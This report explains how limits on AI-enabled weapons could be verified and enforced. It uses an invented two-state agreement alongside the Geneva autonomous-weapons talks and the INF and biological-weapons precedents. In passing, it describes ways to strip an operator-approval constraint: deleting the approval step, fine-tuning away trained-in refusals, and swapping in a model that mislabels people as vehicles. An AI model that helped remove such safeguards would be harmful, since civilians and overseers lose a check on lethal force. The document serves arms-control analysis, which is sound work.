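# Verifying and enforcing limits on AI-enabled weapons when states can build new ones

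## AI-enabled weapons, limits on them, and how a new system can evade a limit

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a system that directs weapons, in which artificial intelligence (AI) performs part of finding, choosing or attacking targets. AI has no settled definition, but the US Department of Defense's 2018 AI strategy defined it broadly as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence" (quoted in Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*). An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Some autonomous weapons don't need AI, such as a ship's gun that fires at anything approaching above a set speed. A drone whose AI only suggests targets to an operator is AI-enabled but not autonomous.

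States limit weapons at different stages of their life. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes treaties to stop a technology from spreading, bans on developing or stockpiling a weapon, caps on numbers, and rules about use in war. A ban on all military AI looks out of reach. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre liken AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine and expect that states could at most prohibit some applications. One such prohibition would be a constraint, meaning an agreed limit on what a weapon's AI may do, such as a rule that it may attack people only after an operator approves. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without concluding a treaty.

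A constraint on a weapon's AI system is easier to escape than a cap on missiles. A state has to build more missiles to exceed a cap, but it can free its existing drones from a constraint by changing their software or training a new AI system that never had the constraint. Whether such a limit is worth signing depends on whether other parties would discover the change in time, how much the change costs, and whether the prospect of a penalty would deter the state.

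### Small models on weapons, large models behind them

A model is a trained AI system, and small models run on the weapon itself. On a drone, the model labels what appears in each camera frame (a truck, a person, a tree), then keeps the chosen object in view while the drone closes in. Such a model has to fit on a light, low-power chip and produce answers many times a second, so it can do only a narrow range of tasks. Militaries value it because it keeps working after jamming has cut the radio link to the operator, which is also when a rule requiring the operator's approval is the greatest handicap.

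Large models run on servers in a data centre or command post and help people direct weapons. Staff officers might use one to sift intelligence reports, rank possible targets, draft a plan of attack or divide tasks among many drones. Lamberth and Scharre point out that large models such as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, are increasingly general-purpose, so capabilities with security uses arrive together with civilian ones.

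Training a large model that plans and directs is easier to detect than training a small one that runs inside a drone. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on monitoring the most advanced AI, describes a large training run as a fairly visible industrial event because it requires chips, power and coordination. A model that only has to recognise trucks and people needs nothing on that scale. Proposals to monitor data centres therefore apply to the large models but hardly at all to the small ones.

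### How developers make, alter and copy a model

Training starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, which at first produce useless answers. Developers supply examples, such as aerial photographs on which people have outlined every vehicle. A program compares the model's answer with the correct one, calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error, and adjusts it slightly. After many repetitions, the model gives good answers on photographs that were not among the examples. Nobody writes rules for recognising a truck, so an inspector who opened the file of weights would find only numbers, and would mostly have to run the model to learn what it does.

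Compute means the computing hardware and operations used to train or run AI. Analysts count the operations in FLOP, and each FLOP is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Lamberth and Scharre stress that training a large model takes enormous compute, while running the finished model generally takes far less.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model at far lower cost than training a new one. A developer could fine-tune a model that recognises vehicles in daylight on thousands of thermal images of soldiers. Copying a model is cheaper still, since its weights are a file. Meta tried to limit access to its language model LLaMA, but someone leaked it on the internet forum 4chan. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Lamberth and Scharre report that open equivalents of GPT-3 and of the image generator DALL·E appeared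 14 and 15 months after the originals, respectively.

Installing a model means loading its file onto the weapon's processor by cable, memory card or radio. The processor also runs a separate control program, which determines how the weapon responds to the model's output. On a drone, the model identifies a person and their position, and the control program may then send the picture to the operator and hold fire until the operator approves. This approval step would usually be part of the control program, and an engineer can delete it in an afternoon. Developers can also train a limit into a large model's weights so that the model declines certain requests, but fine-tuning can remove that limit.

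### An invented agreement and three ways around it

Suppose two states, A and B, agree that no weapon may attack people without an operator's approval. Attacks on empty vehicles need no approval. Each state declares 1,000 armed drones and lets the other's inspectors examine them. Two years later, State B expects a war with heavy jamming and wants an unconstrained system, meaning one built or altered so that the agreed constraint does not bind it.

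The easiest way for State B to evade the limit is to edit the control program on the declared drones so that the program no longer waits for the operator. The drones, their sensors and their models stay the same.

State B can also defeat the constraint by leaving the control program unchanged and replacing the model, perhaps with an open-weight one that its engineers have fine-tuned. If the control program requires approval whenever the model reports a person, a model that labels people as vehicles will cause the program to skip that step. An inspector who read only the control program would find nothing wrong with it.

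State B's remaining route is to secretly train a new system at an undeclared site, then either keep it in reserve for the declared drones or put it into drones that State A does not know about. This takes longer and costs more than the other routes, though how much more depends on whether the system is a small model for recognising targets or a large one for directing a campaign.

### Verification, enforcement and time

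Verification is the process parties to an agreement use to judge whether the others are keeping it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) points out that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on verification. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, divides the process into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution.

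The treaty's wording matters because states can interpret an undefined term differently. The 2002 Moscow Treaty capped US and Russian strategic warheads without an agreed definition of which warheads counted. Each side declared its own number, and according to Woolf neither had the means to confirm the other's. "Approval" could be just as ambiguous. An operator may approve one target on a screen, or approve every armed person within a square kilometre for the next hour, and State B could call both approval.

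States monitor compliance through national technical means, such as satellites and signals interception, which don't require the other side's cooperation, and through inspections and data exchanges that the treaty provides for. Analysts sort the results, and political leaders then decide whether they amount to a breach. Woolf calls this evaluation essentially political and accepts that no treaty is fully verifiable. Daley gives the example of the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate rather than a seismologist's calculation. The treaty of that year left out underground tests, the category that needed inspectors.

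Enforcement consists of the actions other parties take against a state they find in breach, and the threat of those actions beforehand. Woolf's resolution stage covers the milder responses, from a diplomatic complaint to changes in one's own forces. At the extreme, the injured state leaves the treaty and rearms. Detecting a violation does not guarantee any response. Many American critics of the treaties of the 1970s and 1980s believed that the United States would lack the will or the means to respond even to violations it had discovered. If so, better monitoring would not have improved enforcement.

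Timely detection is the discovery of a breach early enough to keep the violator from benefiting. The phrase comes from nuclear inspections. *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept* (Larrimore, 2012) cites the standard inspection agreement, whose objective is the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. US officials in the 1970s applied a similar test to missile treaties, asking whether they could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted to catch lesser violations too, but a 1985 study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI concluded that only the earlier test could sustain a workable system.

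Breakout means leaving a limit, openly or secretly, fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. Let *b* be the time from State B's first step to a usable advantage, *d* the time from that step until State A discovers it, and *r* the time State A needs to respond. State A detects the move in time only if *d* + *r* is less than *b*. To illustrate with invented numbers, if secret training and fielding take State B eight months and State A needs five to prepare defences, State A has to discover the project within the first three. If State B needs only a software change that takes one night, *b* is a day and quarterly inspections are far too infrequent.

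Software also complicates the idea of a militarily significant violation. One illegal missile matters little to a large power, and building several hundred requires factories. One drone with an altered program also matters little, but State B can copy the program to the other 999 drones as fast as it can load the files.

### What State A could notice, and when

State A could catch State B developing the new software, installing it on weapons, or using those weapons to attack. The evidence depends on the route State B takes to evade the limit.

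| Route | Development | Installation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software change | A few programmers editing existing code; nothing visible from outside | Control program differs from the version inspectors approved | Attacks on people with no approval signal; logs or wreckage with altered code |
| Model swap | Nothing, if State B downloads a finished model; some computing and new images, if it fine-tunes | File of weights differs from the approved one | The same, with people recorded as vehicles |
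| Secret training | Large model: chips, power demand, cooling. Small model: collection of images, test flights | New files on declared drones, or none that inspectors can reach if the drones are undeclared | The same, possibly from an unfamiliar type of drone |

Evidence from development comes earliest and is the most ambiguous. A model that finds people in aerial pictures can serve mountain rescuers or an army. Its training looks the same for either use, and the difference shows only when someone attaches the model to a warhead. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) treats this as a general dilemma of arms control, because almost all technology has civilian uses that states do not want to give up. Early evidence is still valuable because it can give warning. Daley, writing about large training runs rather than weapons, argues that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after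 developers have finished and copied the model provides information but no warning.

The evidence is more specific at installation, because a file changes, but someone has to be checking for the change. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one of the same kind, because the algorithm isn't visible as the sensors are. They also note that a state could update a weapon's software after the inspectors leave, far more quickly than it could build another missile. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) called an on-site inspection "just a snapshot" of one time and place, and that limitation matters more when the banned item is a file.

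Using a weapon produces the most dramatic evidence, but only after people have died, and even that evidence may be inconclusive. From the ground, an attack that an operator approved looks the same as one that nobody approved. State A might point to drones that kept choosing new targets after jamming had cut every link, and State B could answer that the operator had approved all the targets as a group beforehand. If State A captured the drones intact and could read their memory, it would have better proof.

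### Declared weapons and undeclared ones

Suppose State A's inspectors examine all 1,000 declared drones without error and find that every one waits for approval. The inspection would confirm State B's declaration about those drones, but it would not reveal a drone in a depot that State B left off the list, or a memory card in a safe.

Nuclear inspectors draw this distinction by calling a declaration correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, therefore aims separately to detect three things in states under comprehensive inspection, namely the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. These correspond only loosely to State B's routes, but in both cases detecting the last requires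 methods that the others do not.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned in Iraq that inspecting declared facilities can miss undeclared work. Before 1991 its inspectors visited the declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but these took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). The Washington Institute, a US think tank, reports that after the Gulf War inspectors found thirty sites with nuclear activities, of which Iraq had declared only one as containing nuclear material. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, this discovery exposed the flaw in checking facility by facility. In 1997 the agency gained wider powers to look for undeclared work. But nuclear inspectors look for physical material and equipment, whereas an AI model's weights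 are a file that takes up almost no room and that a state can copy to several places.

### Why State B might refuse inspectors even if it is honest

State A could close some of these gaps if State B let A's inspectors go anywhere and read any code. But access that proves compliance may also reveal secrets that make the inspected state less secure, a problem known as the transparency-security tradeoff. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) regard this tradeoff as the main impediment to arms control. In their model, a deal is possible only if monitoring is likely enough to reveal cheating and does not give the monitoring state too large a military advantage. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. Where this effect is strong, no level of access meets both requirements, so the states cannot reach a deal.

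Their cases include the great powers between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections for fear of exposing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement covered only the building of capital ships, the largest warships, which each side could check through espionage without sending inspectors. On their reading, Iraq's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to exploit them to overthrow it, not because it had weapons to hide.

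Drone software seems to be one of the hard cases. Inspectors who read the code to check whether a drone waits for approval may also learn how it navigates under jamming and what its operators can override, and testing the model would show them what kind of camouflage fools it. Lamberth and Scharre hope for future techniques that verify a program's behaviour without revealing private information. Until such techniques work on real weapons, State B's refusal to open its code would be weak evidence of cheating, because an honest State B would also have good reason to refuse.

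## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States A and B have a clearer rule than any that real governments have agreed on for autonomous weapons. The real talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that have indiscriminate effects or cause excessive suffering. Its protocols deal with particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Most parties now want to negotiate another protocol on autonomous weapons.

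The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block what many others support, as Anews, a Turkish news channel, explains. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups blamed years of stalemate largely on states that exploit this rule. Other governments value the forum because the major military powers take part. Japan and South Korea made that point at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

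Diplomats held three expert meetings between 2014 and 2016. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) then created a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty or a political declaration, and the elements are its possible contents. The group adopted its elements in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

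### Two more years, and no decision on a treaty

The Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026, gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 rather than opening treaty negotiations based on the elements. The group will develop an instrument and recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

The conference settled on the word "develop" in the mandate because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, attributes this account to the conference's president, Julien Thöni. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". However, the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Procedural disputes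 also kept the conference from reviewing how well the parties carry out the existing Convention.

Governments could move the talks to another forum. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots has suggested using the Assembly. A few objectors could not block a text there, but they could stay out of the resulting treaty. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks outside the Convention.

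### Positions and reasons

Support for a binding instrument grew during the year. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that 76 states favoured negotiations in September, 70 of them parties to the Convention. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria argued at the preparatory meeting that militaries are adopting the technology too fast for talks to continue without a clear aim. It also feared that, without a common rule, each government would interpret the law in its own way.

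The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, worries that commanders cannot reliably predict or limit what an autonomous weapon will do, and so cannot be sure it will spare civilians. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. Under the proposal, states could use other autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not against a house that soldiers occupy.

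Russia opposes new binding rules. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that he had heard no convincing case for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons can reduce humanitarian harm. Russia accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to choose the form of control. That would make verification very difficult, because states would have no common standard for judging one another's weapons.

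The United States also opposed binding rules in November, according to RTS. In September its delegate had asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups to work out how existing law applies to these weapons. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice to build confidence. India wanted more deliberation too, and cautioned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research. China welcomed the elements and asked for a mandate acceptable to all, but did not say in that speech whether the result should be binding.

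### Rules on use and rules on development

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, shows what the group's members had provisionally agreed before the final bargaining. Its prohibitions mostly concern use. States would not be allowed to use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. They would also have to maintain "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for instance by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

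The draft's provisions on development were mainly recommendations. States "should" review whether a new weapon would be legal, test it in realistic conditions and reduce bias in its data. Under one stricter paragraph, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from a minimum kept for training and countermeasures.

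The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed the paragraph on manufacturing on 3 September, a day before the session was due to end. He said some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Brazil hoped later talks would settle the matter. The exchange appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript.

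Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted version also dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Traceability would have mattered for verification, because an investigator with a captured drone would need to reconstruct how it came to attack a particular target.

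The December draft gave states no way to check on one another. It had no declarations of weapons, inspections, complaints procedure or penalties for breaches. Each state would investigate incidents through its own internal mechanisms, and states could voluntarily share how they conduct legal reviews. The summary of the adopted elements by in den Bosch also mentions no means of verification. In the transcript, France's delegate lists "verification measures" among the contents, but this may be an interpreting or transcription error, since neither in den Bosch nor Human Rights Watch describes any.

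According to a UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate said before the report was adopted that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data. Inspectors from one state would need to see another state's code to learn whether its drones wait for approval.

### Secret training under the Geneva elements

State B could secretly train its unconstrained system without breaching the elements. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) made clear when the final round of talks began that the elements are not binding. Turning them into a binding protocol would change little for State B at this stage, because the main prohibitions apply to use and State B has only trained a model.

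Even the deleted ban on manufacturing would probably not have covered State B's new drones, because it applied only to weapons that nobody could use lawfully. A commander might lawfully send a drone that attacks soldiers without human approval over a stretch of front line that every civilian has left. The ban would not cover that drone merely because a less careful commander could misuse it. State B might have to review whether the new weapon is legal, but its own lawyers would do the review and could keep the result secret.

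State B's cheapest route, editing the control program of the declared drones, is also poorly covered. The December draft called for states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Deleting the approval step would surely have counted as such a modification. But the group could not agree on the review provision in September, and France and the United States both listed the review of modified weapons as unresolved.

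The elements also lack the constraint that States A and B agreed on. Enemy soldiers are generally lawful targets in war, and a requirement for "control" does not necessarily mean that an operator approves each attack. Türkiye said on record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control. The ICRC's proposed ban is closer to the constraint in the example, and its words "designed or used" would also cover development. But State A would need the drones' software or State B's internal documents to prove what State B had designed the drones to do.

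### Definitions that an inspector can and cannot check

An inspector can check compliance with a rule only if the rule is defined by something the inspector can observe. In a statement on autonomous weapons, the United States (2020) described a missile that can recognise and attack tanks. The US military classes the missile as semi-autonomous if an operator identifies a particular tank and fires the missile at it, but as autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and find a tank for itself. An inspector could not tell from examining the missile which way its owner intends to use it.

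The December draft described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. An earlier version, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, had only "select and engage". Adding "identify" narrows the definition, because a weapon must then perform all three tasks to meet it. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, treats selection as the core task because it separates autonomous weapons from tools that only inform a human's choice of target.

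Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch recorded that the final definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. This seems to let inspectors examine the weapon and ignore its owner's stated purpose, but a drone's capability depends on its software. A small software edit would let State B's declared drones attack without approval. If "capable" includes what a drone could do after such an edit, the definition covers a great many drones that militaries now treat as operator-controlled. State B can pass the inspection and make the edit afterward if the word covers only what the installed software allows.

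In den Bosch also explained that a weapon still counts as autonomous if officers tell it to attack anything in a certain class, such as tanks, because the weapon chooses the targets. If officers pick out a particular formation, they have chosen the targets themselves, which apparently takes the weapon outside the definition. After an attack, State B could cite this distinction in the agreed text to support its excuse of group approval.

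*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a 2025 paper by the AI researchers Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, proposes a different starting point. States would apply extra oversight to any military system that meets two criteria. The system must need machine learning to function, in a way that brings risks particular to AI, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar surroundings. It must also contribute to decisions about lethal force with some degree of autonomy, "with or without human oversight". This definition would cover software that recommends targets to commanders, but not the Israeli Harpy, a 1980s drone that homes in on radar signals, because the Harpy tracks its targets by simple and predictable means.

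For State A, the advantage of Simmons-Edler and colleagues' definition is that it would cover the drones whether or not an operator approves their attacks. The researchers point out that some weapons can switch between modes in which a human authorises the attack and modes in which the AI carries it out. A definition that depended on the mode would let a state move its drones in and out of the rules by changing a software setting.

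State A would still need access to the software, at least to confirm that a drone depends on machine learning. The definition identifies only which systems need oversight, so a treaty would also need a rule on approval and a way to check it. The United States objects to technical criteria on the grounds that advances in the field may make them obsolete. It prefers to define autonomous weapons by function, based on whether their users can rely on them to select and engage targets.

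### Whether a rule without verification is worth having

The case for an unverified rule is that it can still change behaviour. Military lawyers could cite it when they review a new weapon, engineers could refuse to work on forbidden ones, and other governments could use it as an agreed standard for condemning an attack. The Convention already has one such rule. In 1995 its parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, without creating an inspectorate, and such lasers have not become a regular weapon of war.

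The final bargaining in Geneva offers some support for this view. Governments argued over a non-binding text until the last night, and Türkiye wanted its interpretation on the official record. They would have had little reason to do so if they expected the text to have no effect. India's worry about stigma also supports this view, since norms work through stigma when nobody can inspect.

The opposing argument is that such a rule binds only states that choose to obey it. Suppose State A keeps the approval step and State B secretly deletes it. If jamming cuts the radio links in a war, State A's drones will hold their fire while State B's keep attacking. State A can foresee this disadvantage, so it may delete its own approval step as a precaution. Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal, that monitoring be likely enough to reveal cheating, is not met at all.

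This second argument seems stronger for a constraint like the one in the example. Armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much because they had other ways to disable soldiers, whereas drones that keep working through jamming may decide battles. A norm also depends on people being able to see violations. Journalists and investigators can document an attack that kills civilians, so an unverified rule might still restrain how State B uses its drones in populated areas. But nobody outside State B would see an engineer remove the constraint by deleting a few lines of code.

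## New weapons under a ban: the INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention

Nobody has yet tested an inspection system for AI-enabled weapons, but two older treaties offer evidence of what happens when a party builds a weapon it has agreed to give up. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty gave American and Soviet inspectors unusually close access to each other's missiles. The United States later accused Russia of building a new missile that the treaty banned and starting to test it after the inspections had ended. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a party to the convention.

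### Telling a banned missile from a permitted one

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whatever warhead they carried. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, or intercontinental missiles, which fly further than 5,500 km.

The treaty's upper range limit banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile. Both travelled in closed canisters on mobile launchers, which could move at night and avoid detection by satellites. As Coe and Vaynman explain, this is why the United States wanted inspectors on the ground, although it had managed without them for missiles in fixed silos.

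The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had similar first stages, but the complete missiles differed. The SS-20 had two stages and three warheads, while the SS-25 had three stages and one warhead. Article VI of the INF Treaty made room for the SS-25 by letting a party produce a permitted missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) goes further and calls the two missiles "externally identical". An SS-20 could fit inside an SS-25's canister, so an inspector who saw only the canister could not tell which missile it held.

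American inspectors checked for hidden SS-20s at the Votkinsk factory, which assembled the SS-25, and at former SS-20 bases that now housed SS-25s. Missiles left the factory without warheads, so inspectors at the gate X-rayed part of the canister. Missiles at the bases carried warheads, which contain plutonium that emits neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall. The SS-20's three warheads produce a different pattern of neutrons from the SS-25's single warhead. Inspectors held a detector at set points beside the canister and compared the readings with reference measurements from missiles of known type.

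The method suited both sides because it gave inspectors the information they needed under the treaty and revealed little about the warhead's design. It relied on a physical difference that the Soviet Union could not easily disguise. By contrast, a drone that waits for an operator's approval emits nothing to distinguish it from one that acts without approval.

### Why the superpowers accepted inspectors

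The first INF negotiations, from 1980 to 1983, failed. The United States proposed inspections of any missile-related facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it expected the inspectors to study weapons that the treaty would not cover. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter American plants, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar. According to Coe and Vaynman, the officials concluded that they could not accept their own proposal.

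In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for continuous access to only one production site. It also devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without exposing the technical details of other missiles made there. Negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations from this limited system. Soviet leaders had decided that their military opposed inspections mostly to conceal waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would embarrass the generals without weakening the country.

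Coe and Vaynman treat the two rounds as a test of their theory that the transparency-security tradeoff prevents most arms control. The same states negotiated over the same missiles, and they reached a deal once a new inspection design had eased the tradeoff. But Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power between the rounds, in 1985. Vaynman's later work gives such changes more weight. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues in her 2026 book that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects more broadly that verification design matters only once both sides are open to a deal. The sensor was probably necessary for the INF Treaty, but this history cannot show that it was sufficient.

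The theory also specifies how good monitoring has to be. In Coe and Vaynman's model, State B decides in each round whether to invest secretly in a banned weapon. A deal that relies on State A's own intelligence can survive only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *k* is the cost to State B of one round of secret work, *λ* is the chance that the round produces the weapon, and *τ* is the chance that State A detects a round that has not yet succeeded. *G* is how much better off State B would be with the weapon than under punishment. *S* is the total benefit of the deal to both states compared with punishment, and *δ* is a discount factor below 1. The left side is the most that State A can threaten to withdraw, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. The right side is State B's expected gain from cheating.

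An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive the condition is. It ignores discounting and sets *S* to 10 and *G* to 30. State A needs to detect at least 38% of unfinished attempts if a round of work costs 1 and succeeds 20% of the time, but at least 86% if the work costs nothing and succeeds 30% of the time. Replacing a drone's software is cheap and likely to succeed, so State A must detect a larger share of attempts. Detection is also harder because the work gives intelligence services less to observe.

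When State A's own intelligence isn't good enough, State B can admit inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections gave State A no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however fast State B could arm. With perfect monitoring, State A would learn of cheating immediately and could respond as quickly as it would without a treaty, so signing would leave it no worse off. On this account, breakout speed alone does not rule out arms control. The obstacle is that inspections good enough to catch a fast violator could also give State A a military advantage. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman find that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

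Two of the model's assumptions fit drones poorly. The first is that one round of work brings only modest progress, so State A has time to react before the next. An overnight software update would leave it almost no time. The second is that a newly armed state reveals its strength at once to gain leverage in bargaining. A state planning a surprise attack would keep its unconstrained system secret, so State A might not discover a violation to punish until the war began.

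### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty allowed inspections for only thirteen years after it took effect. When they ended in 2001, each side had to rely on its national technical means. Vaynman and Volpe interpret the time limit as a way to reduce the security risks of letting foreigners observe military units and installations for a long time.

The United States says that Russia began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s and was flight-testing it by 2008. Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, he said, but to less than 500 km. Each test looked permissible by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned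 range.

American officials raised the matter privately with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of breaking the treaty in July 2014, without naming the missile. In March 2017 a US general told Congress that Russia had deployed it. After the United States named the 9M729 that November, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it could fly as far as 500 km. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. That December, NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the accusation and the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply.

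In January 2019, Russian officers showed foreign military attachés and journalists a launcher and a canister near Moscow and said the missile's range was 480 km. American officials did not attend, arguing that a parked launcher could not show how far its missile flies. Both countries suspended their obligations under the treaty in early February, and the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019.

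Russia in turn accused the United States of breaking the treaty by using banned types of missile as targets in missile-defence tests. It also argued that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, since they are unmanned, fly on wings and deliver weapons. The United States replied that drones, unlike missiles, return to base. This distinction would not exempt the many newer attack drones that destroy themselves on impact.

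Russia's other complaint was about the launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania, which were derived from a naval launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States answered that the land version lacked the software and supporting equipment to fire them. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after leaving the treaty, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a ground-based launcher of the same family. The test illustrates why Russia had little confidence in an assurance that rested partly on missing software, though it did not prove that the Romanian launchers had ever broken the treaty.

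The public could not settle the argument over the 9M729's range because the United States never published its data on the missile's flights. A state that discloses its evidence of cheating may reveal how it collected that evidence, and so lose the ability to detect the next violation. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on this dilemma. Stronger public evidence came only in October 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country. A Ukrainian military source said one had flown more than 1,200 km.

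If the American dates are right, the United States knew of the missile at least three years before it announced the deployment, so *d*, in the terms introduced earlier, was much shorter than *b*. The weak point was the response. Private complaints, public accusations and export restrictions on two Russian arms makers did not stop the missile, and the final American step, withdrawal from the treaty, ended the ban for both sides. The treaty prescribed no penalty for violations, whereas the later nuclear deal with Iran made sanctions return automatically. Ending the inspections in 2001 may have made the alleged violation easier to hide, but INF inspectors mostly visited declared sites and might never have seen a missile under development elsewhere.

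### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A state that suspects another of a violation can consult that state or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the Convention has no formal process for inspection or verification.

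The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the convention. In the early 1970s it founded Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Former officials and historians estimate that the programme employed around 60,000 people at its height, roughly half in Biopreparat and the rest in military and other institutes. Biopreparat's institutes did real civilian work, such as vaccine research, which gave scientists a plausible reason to buy equipment and grow dangerous microbes. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, a working civilian factory concealed an anthrax plant. According to Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, the plant could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year if war approached.

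Physical evidence appeared in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly suspected a weapons accident the next year, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and nobody could visit the laboratory. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not acknowledge that the military was responsible until 1992.

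Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the programme was far larger than Western governments had believed. Britain and the United States confronted Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The hosts denied any offensive work and restricted what the experts could see. Alibek, who had helped to receive them, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account.

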